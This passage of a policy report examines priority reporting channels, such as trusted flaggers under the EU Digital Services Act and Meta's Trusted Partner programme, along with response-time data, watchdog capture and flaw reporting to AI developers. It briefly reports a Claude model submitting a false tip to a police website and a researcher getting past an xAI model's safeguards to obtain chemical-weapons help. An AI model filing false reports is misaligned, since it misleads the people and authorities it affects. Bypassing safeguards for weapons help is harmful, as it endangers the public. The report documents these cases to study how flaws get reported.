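where R is the number of reports from recognised organisations, C the number of reviews, N the total number of reports, and p and q the valid shares for organisations and the public. The formula holds as long as R is no larger than C. Here it gives 20 × 2/3 × 0.6 = 8. The gain disappears if the developer can review everything or if organisations are no more accurate than anyone else. With the German removal rates of 18% and 14% in place of 70% and 10%, priority would find only about half a valid report more.

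Priority may also change how organisations behave. Suppose they send 100 reports instead of 20, and the valid share drops to 30%. Reading them first uses all 100 available reviews and finds 30 valid reports, leaving the public's 280 reports unread.

| Reports from organisations | How the developer chooses | Valid reports found | Of these, from the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 70% valid | At random | 14 | 9.3 |
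| 20, 70% valid | Organisations first | 22 | 8 |
| 100, 30% valid | At random | 15.3 | 7.4 |
| 100, 30% valid | Organisations first | 30 | 0 |
| 100, 30% valid | Their best 20 first, the rest at random | 23.8 | 6.2 |

Priority still does much better in the flooded queue if we only count valid reports, but that count can mislead because it ignores what the reports describe. The 30 valid reports might describe the same three flaws, while one of the 28 that nobody opened might describe a flaw in a field where no recognised organisation works. A report from a parent with a single alarming transcript would also go unread.

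A limit on priority reports avoids the worst of this. The table's last row shows the result if each organisation may mark only a few reports as urgent, 20 between them, and they choose well, so that 14 of the 20 are valid as before. The developer then finds about 24 valid reports, about six fewer than with unrestricted priority. That seems a fair trade for still reading some of the public's reports.

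The question has hardly arisen so far on social media in the EU, because trusted flaggers send so few of the notices. For the same reason, giving their notices priority cannot improve the overall result much.

### Other ways to get serious reports read

A developer might get some of the benefit without giving anyone special status. It could run one good channel, open to everybody, and sort reports by the harm they describe and the evidence they contain. FLARE-AI's standard form would make this sorting easier. In the original queue, a sorting method would beat priority if at least 23 of the 100 reports it selected were valid. Random selection would find about 14 of the 42 valid reports in the queue, so this is not a high bar. However, the sorter has to judge claims it cannot check quickly, and an organisation's track record helps with that. A developer could count the record as one factor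 among several, so that a well-documented report from a stranger still came ahead of a poorly documented one from a famous charity.

Bounties for finding faults attract skilled people whatever their status, and they pay for work that trusted flaggers currently do without funding. They work best for faults that people can reproduce on demand. They can also encourage people to mass-produce easy examples, as happened at DEF CON, and they are a poor fit for helplines, which cannot reasonably seek out callers in crisis to earn a bounty.

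Reporting to a regulator addresses a different weakness, which is that a company can read a report and do nothing. Caio Machado told CIVICUS Lens that a company can change a voluntary threshold whenever it likes, and that its pledge does not bind competitors. By its own count, OpenAI referred more than 200 cases to the police between July and September 2026. Machado observes that readers can learn little from that number about how many credible threats the company missed or how many users it wrongly flagged. The Observatory's researchers want a legal duty on AI companies to monitor and report serious loss-of-control incidents, according to Eastern Eye. Unlike a priority channel, such a duty could cover evidence that outsiders never see. But Machado warns that a broad duty to report users could push companies to send the police ambiguous cases, such as a novelist's draft or a frightened person's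 description of a threat.

Watchdogs can publish their findings without anyone's permission. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) published its chatbot tests, worked with CNN on the violence study and used the findings in *AI PLATFORMS MUST STOP HARMING PEOPLE*, a petition to lawmakers. IBTimes UK reports that companies described changes to their products in response to the study, so public embarrassment can apparently achieve what CCDH's earlier reports through OpenAI's web form did not.

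But faults that make striking stories get more publicity. In the violence study, DeepSeek ended a conversation about long-range rifles with "Happy (and safe) shooting!", and Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* opens with that line. A hiring system that slightly favours men gives journalists no such quote, so an organisation that discovers the bias depends far more on somebody at the company reading its evidence.

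## How fast companies respond to privileged reports

In May 2023 a Facebook user posted a video from a police station in Haiti. It showed people trying to break into a cell that held a suspected gang member, and the soundtrack included a call for a lynching. A member of Meta's Trusted Partner programme reported the video 11 days after it was posted, and Meta removed it eight days later. The video was online for 19 days in total, and a faster response to the report could have shortened that by at most eight.

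Meta's *Measuring Performance of the Trusted Partner Channel* (2025) recounts that the case went to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. The Board agreed that the video broke the rule against inciting violence, but thought Meta should have left it up as newsworthy because the company had acted so late. By that reasoning, delay can make removal the wrong remedy for a post that should have been taken down earlier.

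### When the clock starts and stops

Companies usually measure response time from when they receive a report, while the reporting organisation counts from when it sent it. Internews' *Safety at Stake* (2023), a review of Meta's programme by a non-profit that supports independent media, found that Meta accepted partners' emails only from addresses on an approved list. If someone wrote from another address, the report was lost and the sender got no warning. The organisation would think it was waiting for an answer, but Meta's statistics would not include the case.

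Response times can also look too short if they are measured only to the first reply or decision. Most partners got an automated confirmation, which contains no information about the decision. And a decision may come long before the remedy. One partner told Internews that it had reported posts falsely accusing a man of belonging to ISIS, and Meta replied that the posts did not break its rules. Meta took them down only after the man was murdered and the partner wrote again with a news article about the killing.

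Companies that publish response times tend to publish a median, the time within which they closed half of the cases. The median doesn't show how long the slower half took, which could be days or years.

### Two accounts of Meta's partner programme

Internews has belonged to Meta's Trusted Partner programme since at least 2018 and began complaining to Meta about slow replies in 2019. In 2021 it proposed a joint review. Meta agreed at first but withdrew the next year, so Internews continued the review without Meta, using interviews, surveys and informal conversations.

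Twenty-four organisations took part in the Internews review, just over 5% of the 465 partners that Meta had in February 2023. They came from every major region, and several worked in countries at war or holding elections. Meta does not publish its partners' names, to protect their safety. It also declined to tell them about the review, so Internews could approach only groups it already knew. Internews also included its own experience. The sample was not random, and partners with complaints may have been more willing to talk.

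Almost all of the partners had waited more than a month for at least one answer, and more than a third had waited several months. Nearly all had sent reports that received only an automated confirmation. Internews itself waited 232 days for a reply about posts inciting violence against LGBT people, and Meta then decided to leave the posts up. Two partners had stopped using the channel because of the delays.

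After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, partners in Ukraine typically heard back within 24 to 72 hours, while partners in Ethiopia waited weeks or months to hear about similar reports. Outside Ukraine, the partners with the best experience often avoided the official channel and messaged a Meta employee on WhatsApp or Signal. The sender of one urgent report emailed Meta staff after 12 days without an answer, and Meta resolved the report on day 40.

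Meta refused to give Internews its average response times or say how many reports it never answered. It said it generally expected to review and act on reports within one to five days, blamed the pandemic for delays between 2019 and 2021, and objected that the sample was too small to give an accurate picture.

After the Haiti case, the Oversight Board recommended that Meta assess how quickly and effectively it responded to partners. Meta then published some of the figures Internews had asked for. Meta measures response time from when it receives a case to the final response.

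| Worldwide | April–June 2022 | April–June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to final response | 1.02 days | 0.87 days |
| Cases resolved within five days | 69% | 81% |
| Items reported | over 11,800 | over 49,200 |
| Items sent on to the team that writes the rules | over 40 | over 600 |

The median fell by less than four hours, which few partners would notice. The rise in cases closed within five days is more useful to them, especially since Meta achieved it while the number of items quadrupled.

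These figures conflict less than they seem to with Internews's accounts of months-long waits. One partner that reported often told Internews that most of its reports now got an answer within five days, while about 20% took weeks or never got one. By Meta's own figures, 31% of cases were unresolved after five days in 2022 and 19% in 2024. The partner's estimate is near the lower end of that range.

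Internews also counted partners who had ever had a long wait, whereas Meta counts individual cases. If a partner sent ten reports in the spring of 2022, each with a 31% chance of taking more than five days, the chance of at least one slow answer would be 1 − 0.69^10, or about 98%. At the 2024 rate, it would still be 88%. Nearly every active partner would therefore have had a slow case, even if Meta treated them all alike.

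The Ukrainian and Ethiopian partners' accounts suggest that fast service didn't reach every partner. Internews found that a fairly small number of partners sent a large share of the reports. If those partners also got the fastest service, they would pull down the worldwide median response time while many smaller partners still waited.

Meta's figures also omit the information that would settle the dispute. They do not show how long the slowest fifth of cases took. If 81 cases out of 100 took 0.87 days and the other 19 took 60 days, the median would be 0.87 days, but the average would be about 12 days. Meta does not say how it counts a case that never gets a final response, or how often it removed what partners reported. It groups countries into five regions, so Ukraine's figures are combined with the rest of Europe's and Ethiopia's with the rest of Africa's.

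The volume figures also need careful reading because they count items rather than cases. In early 2023 Meta told Internews that it received about 1,000 cases a month from partners, or about 3,000 a quarter. It had counted 11,800 items in one quarter of 2022, so many cases probably contained several links. If cases grew as fast as items, about 2.6 times as many cases took more than five days in 2024 as in 2022, even though the share that took that long fell.

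A thousand cases a month is only about 33 a day. Internews blamed the delays on understaffing, and the fast replies to Ukraine support that view, since they show how quickly Meta could respond when it made a country a priority. Meta said that more than 50 people in two teams worked on the programme, but not how much of their time it took. It also said that some partners caused delays by sending unclear reports.

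### What trusted flaggers got in 2025

Meta's published figures stop in mid-2024, but organisations accredited under the DSA have since begun to publish their own. Debunk.org, a Lithuanian think tank, reports fraudulent advertising, illegal gambling and banned medical products on Facebook. According to its *2025 Yearly Report of Trusted Flagger Work*, it sent Meta 1,468 reports between April and December, and Meta acted on all but three.

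Meta took an average of 75.4 hours, just over three days, to reach a decision. The weekly average ranged from 7.4 hours to 332.8 hours, or nearly 14 days. The slowest week involved only ten reports and the fastest involved 76, so a high volume of reports does not explain the worst delay.

Speed matters for this kind of content. In one scheme, fraudsters posing as Interpol and other authorities promised refunds to scam victims, often running each advertisement for only 6 to 15 hours. At Meta's average response time, many would have ended before it reached a decision. Removing the pages behind them was still worthwhile because it made the next advertisement harder to place.

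e-Enfance's *Transparency Report 2025* gives a broader view, because the organisation reports to many companies. It runs the French child-protection helpline 3018 and became France's first trusted flagger in November 2024. In 2025 it sent platforms 1,946 notices in that role, each of which took its staff 60 to 75 minutes to prepare. It made another 2,199 removal requests about private messaging services, where trusted flaggers have no right to priority.

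Platforms dealt with some of its notices within hours and others after several weeks, and some they never answered. The helpline also found large differences in how platforms receive notices, which it sorts into six levels:

1. A dedicated portal that recognises trusted flaggers and lets them track notices and appeal.
2. A dedicated email address or form, with priority in principle but no way to see how a notice is progressing.
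3. The general contact point that the DSA requires, with no guarantee of priority and no tracking.
4. A general form or address that mentions trusted flaggers, with priority in principle but no tracking.
5. A general form or address that does not mention them, so that their notices may join the ordinary queue.
6. No working way to report at all.

The table compares these levels with the results for the nine services for which e-Enfance gives full counts.

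| Service | Channel level | Notices | Removals | Removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 1 | 1,021 | 845 | 83% |
| Instagram | 1 | 326 | 181 | 56% |
| Snapchat | 2 | 227 | 97 | 43% |
| X | 4 | 65 | 15 | 23% |
| Blogger | 2 | 63 | 34 | 54% |
| YouTube | 2 | 52 | 18 | 35% |
| Discord | 1 | 44 | 20 | 45% |
| Telegram | 2 | 36 | 29 | 81% |
| Roblox | 4 | 7 | 0 | 0% |

The nine services together removed 67% of what e-Enfance reported, but without TikTok the rate falls to 48%. A good reporting channel does not guarantee removal. Discord has the best kind of portal but removed less than half of what e-Enfance reported, while Telegram has a simpler channel and removed four-fifths. (e-Enfance states a removal rate of 70% for Blogger, but its counts give 54%.)

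X answered all 65 of e-Enfance's notices but removed only 15 items. Respect im Netz (2026), a German trusted flagger, reports that X answered all of its requests on the same day, within an hour on average, faster than any other platform. A company can achieve fast response times by quickly refusing requests. Some of X's refusals to e-Enfance may have been correct, but a regulator looking only at response rates would rank X above TikTok, which answered 98.8% of notices.

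Snapchat, Roblox and Yubo sometimes told e-Enfance that they had taken appropriate measures without saying what these were, so the helpline could not tell the victim whether the content was gone. Other platforms blocked content in France but left it visible abroad, which is at best a partial remedy for a teenager whose intimate pictures are circulating.

Removal rates also depend heavily on the subject. Point de Contact, another French trusted flagger, sent 29,640 notices in 2025, and companies removed 97% of the content. The rate was 99.88% for child protection, according to Better Internet for Kids' *Point de Contact transparency report 2025*, but only 64% for intimate images shared without consent, according to INHOPE's *Point de Contact publishes 2025 transparency report*. Debunk.org's near-perfect record with scam advertisements therefore does not show that Meta would respond equally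 well to notices from a group that reports hate speech.

KPMG reviewed the independent audits that the DSA requires and found that Article 22, on trusted flaggers, was among the provisions that drew the most negative opinions from auditors.

### Privileged and ordinary reports compared

Reporting through a privileged channel appears to improve the chance of removal on some platforms. The evidence that it saves time is weaker, because few organisations have timed the same kind of report through both privileged and ordinary channels.

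Platforms' transparency reports should help show how quickly they respond. The first reports in a common EU format were due at the end of February 2026 (European Commission, *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity*, 2026). Platforms must give separate figures for notices from users and from trusted flaggers, including what they did and how long it took (Creatives Unite, *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*). A difference between the median response times for the two groups would still be hard to interpret, because trusted flaggers may report harder cases or document them better.

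Trusted flaggers on TikTok may at one time have waited longer for a response than ordinary users, despite their priority. TikTok (2025) reported that its median response time to trusted flaggers fell by 20 hours in the first half of 2025, so it must have been at least 20 hours before that. In the second half of the year, the median for ordinary users' reports of illegal hate speech was 3.05 hours, according to Social Media Today. One possible reason for the difference is that software can settle many ordinary reports, while a person has to read an expert's legal argument.

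TikTok recorded only 82 reports from trusted flaggers in that half-year, but e-Enfance alone sent it 1,021 notices during 2025. TikTok may count a submission with many links as one report, or e-Enfance may have sent most of its notices later in the year. It is therefore unclear which notices TikTok's median covers.

The EU's hate speech code has a longer record. Each year, civil society groups report posts for about six weeks and record how the platforms respond. In the 2022 round, 36 organisations, three of them public bodies, sent 2,765 notices through ordinary channels and 869 through privileged channels reserved for the platforms' partners. The European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022) found that the removal rate was 25.4 percentage points higher through the privileged channels, up from 13.5 points the year before. Given the overall removal rate of 63.6%, that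 implies rates of about 58% for ordinary notices and 83% for privileged ones.

With so many notices, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the two groups of posts differed. Organisations often reported a post as ordinary users first and used the reserved channel only if the platform ignored them, a routine that *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech* also describes. The reserved channels therefore received many posts that platforms had already failed to remove, which could lower the channels' removal rate. But the second report gave those posts another chance of being removed, which could raise it.

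Germany's jugendschutz.net, which works to protect young people online, reported 780 cases of illegal hate speech to platforms through the channels open to everyone, according to *Fact sheet No. 9. Germany*. The platforms checked 38% within 24 hours and deleted 25% after this first report. They deleted many of the others only after jugendschutz.net reported them again through its privileged channels or contacted the company directly. INACH's *Fact sheet No. 9*, which covers several countries, concludes from similar work that trusted status "remains essential" for getting hateful comments removed.

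Reporting the same posts through both channels gives better evidence than comparing unrelated posts. However, jugendschutz.net did not send a matching set of posts through the ordinary channel twice, so some of the later deletions might have followed any second request. A fairer test would randomly assign ignored posts to either the privileged channel or a second report through the ordinary one.

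The latest round, from November to December 2025, produced much less favourable results for privileged reporters. The International Network Against Cyber Hate coordinated it, and INACH (2026) published these removal rates:

| Platform | Reported as an ordinary user | Reported as a partner |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 60.4% | 35.5% |
| Instagram | 39.2% | 17.4% |
| TikTok | 61.6% | 66.7% |
| X | about 53% | 52.6% |

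On Facebook and Instagram, partners did far worse than ordinary users. These partners were organisations in the companies' own programmes, not trusted flaggers reporting under the DSA. A low rate would be expected if they again saved the partner channel for posts that Meta had already declined to remove. Some of the percentages may also be based on only a few dozen reports, since the round collected a little over 2,000 cases in total.

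The European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) gives another possible reason. All the platforms in the test except X disputed many of the cases or classed them as errors, and many of the errors seem to have happened because organisations used the wrong channel. The Commission also warns against comparing this round with earlier ones, because the method has changed. Szczepanski's *Online Hate Moderation* (2026) reports a slight fall in overall removals, from roughly 64% in 2022 to 60.6%, but the change in method makes this poor evidence that platforms have become worse.

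Platforms may also behave differently when they know they are being monitored. Before the official monitoring round, the Slovak group digiQ reported hate speech as an ordinary user. Facebook removed 6.1% of it and Instagram 12.1%, and neither reviewed any reports within 24 hours, according to INACH's *DigiQ's Report on Notice and Action mechanism under Article 16*. In the official round a few weeks or months later, Facebook reviewed 72% of reports within 24 hours. But that round covered many countries and languages, while digiQ's test covered only Slovakia, so monitoring may not explain the difference.

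digiQ found that platforms removed more than 85% of the illegal content it flagged through channels for expert organisations across 2025. According to INACH's *digiQ’s 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report*, Facebook's median time to assess an ordinary notice was 41 days. Debunk.org's average of about three days at Meta is much shorter, but the two figures are hard to compare because one is an average and the other a median, and a scam advertisement in Lithuania and a hateful comment in Slovakia probably go to different reviewers.

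TikTok assessed digiQ's ordinary notices in a median of half an hour and left nearly 80% of the content online. Priority handling could hardly have made the assessments faster, and digiQ needed TikTok to decide differently.

Ordinary response times are also so uneven that a small test can mislead. Germany's consumer federation sent test reports to platforms, and response times ranged from 46 minutes at the shopping platform Temu to more than 23 days at TikTok (vzbv, 2026). TikTok answered another of the federation's reports in about two hours. An organisation that compared its privileged report only with the 23-day case would greatly overestimate how much priority speeds up responses.

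Who sends a report can matter even without a formal channel. When the Latvian think tank Providus sent platforms 21 test reports, the platforms reacted only after the authorities contacted them, according to BECID's *Digital Services Act Fails to Protect Baltic Users from Harmful Content*. But the European Audiovisual Observatory notes that Spotify removed little even after jugendschutz.net approached it as a public institution.

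Trusted flaggers told Sekwenz and colleagues that platforms had become faster. They may well be right, but most of them could compare only with their own earlier experience, when the platforms' staff, software and rules were also different.

### Replies from AI developers

The evidence on AI developers is much thinner and mostly concerns whether they reply at all. CCDH sent 20 reports to OpenAI and received one reply. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes a worse case. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety programme MATS, found a way around the safeguards on a model made by xAI, now called SpaceXAI. Barton-Cooper followed the company's instructions and emailed its safety address with evidence that the model would give dangerous help with chemical weapons. By August 2026 Barton-Cooper had received only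 an automated response.

A company that does not reply to a report may still have read it and fixed the problem. But without a reply, the reporter cannot tell how long the company took to respond, and other researchers cannot tell whether they need to report the same fault.

Google doesn't confirm receipt of some reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the thumbs-down button in its chatbot, which lets users label an answer as unsafe. They received no acknowledgement and had no way to track the report. A separate form for legal problems includes a warning that submitting it does not guarantee any action. An organisation could record when it sent such a report, but without a reply it could not calculate a response time.

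Personal contacts seem to help, much as they did at Meta. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. The developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute how serious its findings are, decide when to update their safeguards, and don't promise to act on any particular report. Outside the companies' formal reward schemes, the two researchers had to approach people they knew on the right teams to get attention. A helpline with no such contacts would have to rely on the public form.

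Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that legal caution explains some of the silence. A company that acknowledges a report creates a record that it knew about the danger, which someone harmed later could use in court. This is plausible, but they offer no direct evidence that it caused the silence in this case. An outsider couldn't distinguish it from understaffing or a badly monitored inbox.

None of these accounts gives a typical response time for any developer, and they cannot show how much faster developers would respond to a privileged flaw report. The figures for platforms are no substitute, because correcting a model can take much longer than deleting a post.

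If testers can reproduce a fault, they can measure how long the developer takes to fix it without the developer's help, by repeating the original test at intervals until the fault stops appearing.

Developers can also be slow to notice harm that no outsider has reported to them. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic took about two months to detect and disclose this, a delay the police called "unacceptable", as Fortune reported in October. The delay shows how long Anthropic took to find the problem on its own, not how fast it responds to reports. The police site had marked the tip as spam. A priority channel would have shortened the delay only if someone had realised that the tip came from an AI system and known which company to tell.

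## Dependence on the companies being watched

An organisation that waits months for a company's answer can complain in public, but this is harder if it needs the company's money or goodwill. Internews published a critical review of Meta's Trusted Partner programme in 2023 even though it belonged to the programme and received funds from Meta.

A watchdog can be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the company it watches, in at least five ways. The company may pay the watchdog, or the watchdog may fear losing its access. The company may admit only friendly groups, or bind members to confidentiality. Finally, unpaid moderation work may use up time that members would otherwise spend scrutinising the company.

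Capture is hard to prove because a funded group that publishes little criticism may be holding back, or may have found little to criticise. A good test would compare the group's work before and after it received the money, or with the work of similar groups that took none. Internews and Sekwenz et al. relied mainly on interviews, which can uncover pressure on an organisation but cannot measure how much it changed the organisation's behaviour.

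### Money from platforms and developers

Meta does not pay partners for their reports. But it told Internews that since 2021 it had donated to partners outside North America and Western Europe that showed "consistent engagement with the channel". Meta said roughly half of its partners in Latin America, Asia, Africa and the Middle East had received such a donation. It described the donations as support for a more resilient and independent civil society.

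The grant condition rewards organisations for using the reporting channel, even if they criticise Meta harshly. But a partner that stopped reporting out of frustration, as two did, might lose its chance of a grant. None of the partners Internews interviewed had received one of these grants, so the interviews cannot show whether the money affected what recipients said. Some partners thought Meta should compensate them, while others thought its money would compromise their integrity and make it harder to criticise the company.

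A company can also withdraw funding for reasons unrelated to the recipient. Meta's January 2025 announcement that it would end professional fact-checking in the United States left fact-checkers in other countries uncertain about their futures, according to Michigan Public's *Meta built a global fact-checking operation. Will it survive?* (2025).

The DSA requires trusted flaggers to be independent of platforms but does not forbid them from taking platforms' money. The European Commission's draft guidelines call such funding "not, in itself, incompatible" with independence, according to Euroconsumers' *Input to the European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Trusted Flagger Mechanism* (2026). One trusted flagger that Sekwenz and colleagues interviewed described a stricter test, in which an applicant had to prove that it received no platform funding or only negligible amounts. One national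 regulator might therefore accept a grant that another would reject.

All seven organisations in that study disclosed their sources of funding, which included governments, donors, corporate members and, in some cases, platforms. But readers can't tell from a list of funders how dependent an organisation is. A grant of €20,000 is 2% of a €1 million budget but 40% of a €50,000 one, and only the second organisation would have to lay off staff if it lost the grant.

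Euroconsumers wants regulators to request extra information about funding only when they have concrete reasons to doubt an applicant's independence. This would save small organisations some paperwork, but the reasons for doubt may be in the funding agreements that regulators would no longer routinely see. Euroconsumers also has a stake in the rule, since it regards partnerships with companies as a normal part of a consumer organisation's work.

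AI developers have begun to fund civil society too. In December 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, announced about $40 million in grants to more than 200 American non-profits. The fund was for community organisations in general, not for watchdogs, and recipients could spend the money as they chose. This reduces OpenAI's control over their work, but a recipient that hopes for another grant still has a reason to soften its criticism of the company.

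Joint campaigns create a different tie between watchdogs and companies. In January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media, an American children's advocacy group, merged their rival proposals for a California ballot measure on children's use of chatbots. Common Sense Media may have won more from OpenAI by negotiating than it could have by opposing it. But the group also publishes safety ratings of AI products, so it has to rate the products of a company that has been its political ally. The alliance alone doesn't show that its ratings have become more lenient, but a reader could check by comparing its ratings of OpenAI's products with those of other reviewers, before and after the alliance.

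### What criticism can cost

Internews kept the partners in its review anonymous so that they could speak freely. It also withheld most of their countries, because Meta has at most a handful of partners in each and could have worked out who was talking. Hiding their identities from Meta suggests that the partners worried about the company's reaction, though some had reason to fear governments or armed groups more.

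Some Meta employees answer private messages from certain partners as a favour, and they can stop without any formal decision to expel those partners. A trusted flagger can lose informal help in the same way, even though no platform can revoke its status.

A campaigning outlet has reported that Meta cut Internews off after Internews criticised it. The two organisations' own documents neither confirm this nor rule it out. In its July 2023 review, Internews called itself an active partner and said it intended to keep working with Meta. Meta's page on the programme names Internews as a partner, but it dates from January 2023, before the review. Meta could have expelled Internews after both were published. A dated letter ending the partnership would show whether that happened, but not why.

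Meta's conduct during the review is better documented. It refused to tell other partners about the project, which made criticism harder to collect. But it did answer Internews's questions after eight months, and it sent written comments on the draft, which Internews published in full.

In 2025 OpenAI put pressure on critics who had no privileged access to lose. It subpoenaed them for documents while defending itself against Elon Musk's lawsuit over its plans to restructure. NBC News counted at least seven non-profits that received subpoenas.

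Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, wrote that October that a sheriff's deputy had served the papers at his home. The papers included a demand for his private messages about SB 53, the California AI law that Encode had supported. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding it. Calvin said Musk was not funding Encode. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised the company over the episode.

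A company in a lawsuit may reasonably ask whether its opponent is paying its critics, but messages about state legislation have little to do with that question. A small charity has to pay a lawyer even to object to a subpoena. The subpoenas could deter a group that was considering whether to publish a flaw, though they don't prove that OpenAI meant to silence anyone. Tech Policy Press' *The Difficult Life of Trusted Flaggers* describes a similar burden on people in the United States who studied online misinformation and then had to spend time and money on lawsuits. A priority channel would not protect an organisation from this unless the channel's terms also limited legal action against people who report in good faith.

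### Friendly members and confidential terms

A company can end up with compliant partners without changing any partner's mind, by admitting only organisations that already share its priorities. A developer could, for instance, admit groups that worry about future catastrophes and leave out those that accuse its current chatbot of harming teenagers. Each partner may be honest, but together they will miss whatever the excluded organisations would have reported.

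*On "Trusted" Flaggers* (Appelman and Leerssen, 2022) cites work by the legal scholar Brenda Dvoskin, who found that groups seeking stricter moderation had more success with platforms than groups defending free expression. This is consistent with biased selection, but the stricter groups might also have been better organised or more numerous. Internews is a counterexample, since Meta admitted it early and it became a persistent critic of the company.

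The choice of partner organisations matters more where there are few of them. According to Internews, Meta has only one or two Trusted Partners in most of the countries where it has any, so local activists and journalists who need help with an account or a threat go through them. If Meta picked a timid organisation, everyone who relied on it would be affected.

Confidentiality can hide such problems. In 2022 Appelman and Leerssen found that all of YouTube's trusted flaggers were subject to a non-disclosure agreement. YouTube also did not publish a list of the flaggers, or figures on how many there were, how much they reported or how often it removed what they reported. A flagger that thought the programme was failing could not easily find out whether others had the same experience.

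Keeping the names of Meta's partners secret protects people. But when Internews asked how many partners Meta had in each region of the world, Meta did not give the numbers, even though they would have identified nobody.

For flaw reports, the end date of a confidentiality agreement matters most. A developer may fairly ask an organisation to keep an exploitable flaw secret until it is fixed. But if the agreement has no end date, the developer can leave the flaw in place and the organisation can never warn the public.

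### Doing the company's work without pay

Meta depends on partners for some moderation decisions, such as whether a rumour is false and likely to cause violence, although it can disregard their advice. Partners do this work unpaid, and one complained to Internews that it was not their job "to clean up [Meta's] mess". A trusted flagger in Sekwenz and colleagues' study similarly felt that platforms were shifting their responsibility for illegal content onto outsiders.

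The French helpline e-Enfance spent about 1,950 to 2,430 hours preparing its notices to platforms in 2025, more than a full-time job, and tracking the replies takes longer still. An organisation that does this work has less time to investigate why the same harm keeps recurring. Its funders may make this worse if they judge it by the number of posts it gets removed.

Internews found that the partners that reported most regularly had funding from bodies such as the US aid agency USAID, the United Nations Development Programme and the European Commission for projects to monitor harmful content. It concluded that millions of dollars of public aid were in effect subsidising Meta. It did not show its calculation, but the estimate is plausible, since $2 million across 465 partners is only about $4,300 each.

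It is less certain whether this work replaces Meta's own. Internews understood that the company's 2022 layoffs had affected the programme, but did not show that Meta cut staff because partners were doing the work of those staff. Most partners it interviewed were willing to continue unpaid if Meta made the programme work properly.

The same could happen with AI. A developer that invites a suicide-prevention charity to report flaws might start sending it each new model to test before release. The charity would probably agree, because the testing could save lives. Within a year, the charity's experts might be doing work that the developer should have hired people to do, on the developer's launch schedule.

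### Expertise, unaccountable power or display

Appelman and Leerssen describe three ways to understand trusted flagging. In the most favourable, the organisations supply expertise that platforms lack and represent people whom platforms overlook. But a company can ignore that expertise. One of Meta's partners told Internews that in its country, a post telling readers to "go kiss him" could be an instruction to kill the man named. The partner explained this to Meta, but said the company was not interested.

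On a more critical reading, trusted flagging lets powerful interests control speech without being accountable for it. Flaggers exist to get material removed and have no duty to protect free expression, and a platform can blame them for a bad removal. Appelman and Leerssen conclude that trusted flagging has mainly served police forces and copyright owners, which have the money to monitor platforms on a large scale and the influence to demand attention.

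Appelman and Leerssen interpret trusted flagging as largely a display of inclusion. Platforms can advertise their charity partners while changing little about how they moderate. Facebook's own systems found 96.5% of the hate speech it removed in 2021, so outside flaggers can't have accounted for much of it. Several of Meta's partners felt that their consultations were for show. "It is all to make us feel special and keep us quiet," one told Internews. Meta cited a secure reporting tool as an example of deep consultation. A partner that had asked for such a tool in 2018 said it had been consulted only after a prototype existed and had barely used the finished tool.

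The 96.5% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it covers only what Facebook removed, leaving out everything that both the software and the flaggers missed. It also gives a crude slur the same weight as a coded death threat, which software is much less likely to recognise. And outsiders' share of reports can be large. Under Germany's former law on social networks, complaint bodies accounted for 35% of the complaints YouTube received, though only 3% of Facebook's. YouTube could not verify that the senders belonged to such bodies.

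Appelman and Leerssen think ordinary flagging can't compete with automation, because a notice about one post usually removes only that post. This argument about scale also applies less well to AI, where one good flaw report can lead a developer to change how a model answers millions of people. A few reports could therefore matter a great deal, but a developer could just as easily collect them and change nothing. Outsiders would have to retest the model to find out whether the developer had fixed the flaw.

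### Flaggers with something to sell

A commercial flagger may be independent of platforms and still have interests of its own. A brand-protection company's clients, for example, may want legitimate resellers removed as well as counterfeits.

The Commission's draft guidelines recommend closer scrutiny of applicants that have no public-interest mission and whose private interests could reasonably be expected to affect their flagging. A regulator could, for example, compare the accuracy of their notices with that of other flaggers in the same field. eco's *Position Paper on the Commission Draft Guidelines on the trusted flagger mechanism* (2026) objects to treating commercial interests as suspicious in themselves. eco represents about 1,000 internet companies and runs a hotline for reporting illegal content. It argues that a security firm reporting phishing sites for its clients needs to be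 accurate, because false alarms would annoy the clients, damage the firm's credibility with platforms and put its trusted flagger status at risk.

That argument is persuasive for phishing, where a mistaken report may take a client's own site offline, but less so when the mistake harms someone else. If a brand-protection firm wrongly gets a small trader's listing removed, the trader loses the sale and the firm's client may gain one. Accuracy rates might not reflect such mistakes, because many traders never appeal.

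eco itself suggests some better checks. Regulators could examine whether an applicant's notices cause disproportionate damage to legal content, and whether it sends them to the provider best placed to act or just to the most convenient one. They could also publish whose interests a flagger represents. Some private interests will turn out to match the public's. Estonia's banking association, for instance, wants fewer scams aimed at its members' customers, and so do the customers.

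In AI, the difficult applicants would be firms that sell model testing. A firm that reports flaws in a developer's model might be hoping to sell that developer its services, or might already work for a competitor. The DSA's test of independence from platforms would reveal a contract with the developer, but the regulator would learn of a contract with a competitor only if it asked about all of the firm's clients.

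### If company money were forbidden

A ban on company money would help watchdogs stay independent but make their funding problem worse. The rule would be simple to state, and nobody would have to judge whether a particular grant had influenced a particular report. But trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act get no funding with their status, and Brandstätter (2025), in *EU guidance on Digital Services Act ‘trusted flaggers’ has big questions*, argues that the scheme's effectiveness depends on organisations that are well funded and able to stay independent.

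Hotlines for child sexual abuse material would be among the first to suffer from a ban on industry funding. eco points out that many have cooperated with platforms for years, and warns that automatically disqualifying those that accept industry money would damage the fight against illegal content. A ban would have little effect on police units, copyright owners and trade associations, since they have other income. A rule meant to keep companies from buying influence could therefore strengthen the interests that Appelman and Leerssen think already dominate the field. It would also not address problems with access, selection, confidentiality or unpaid work.

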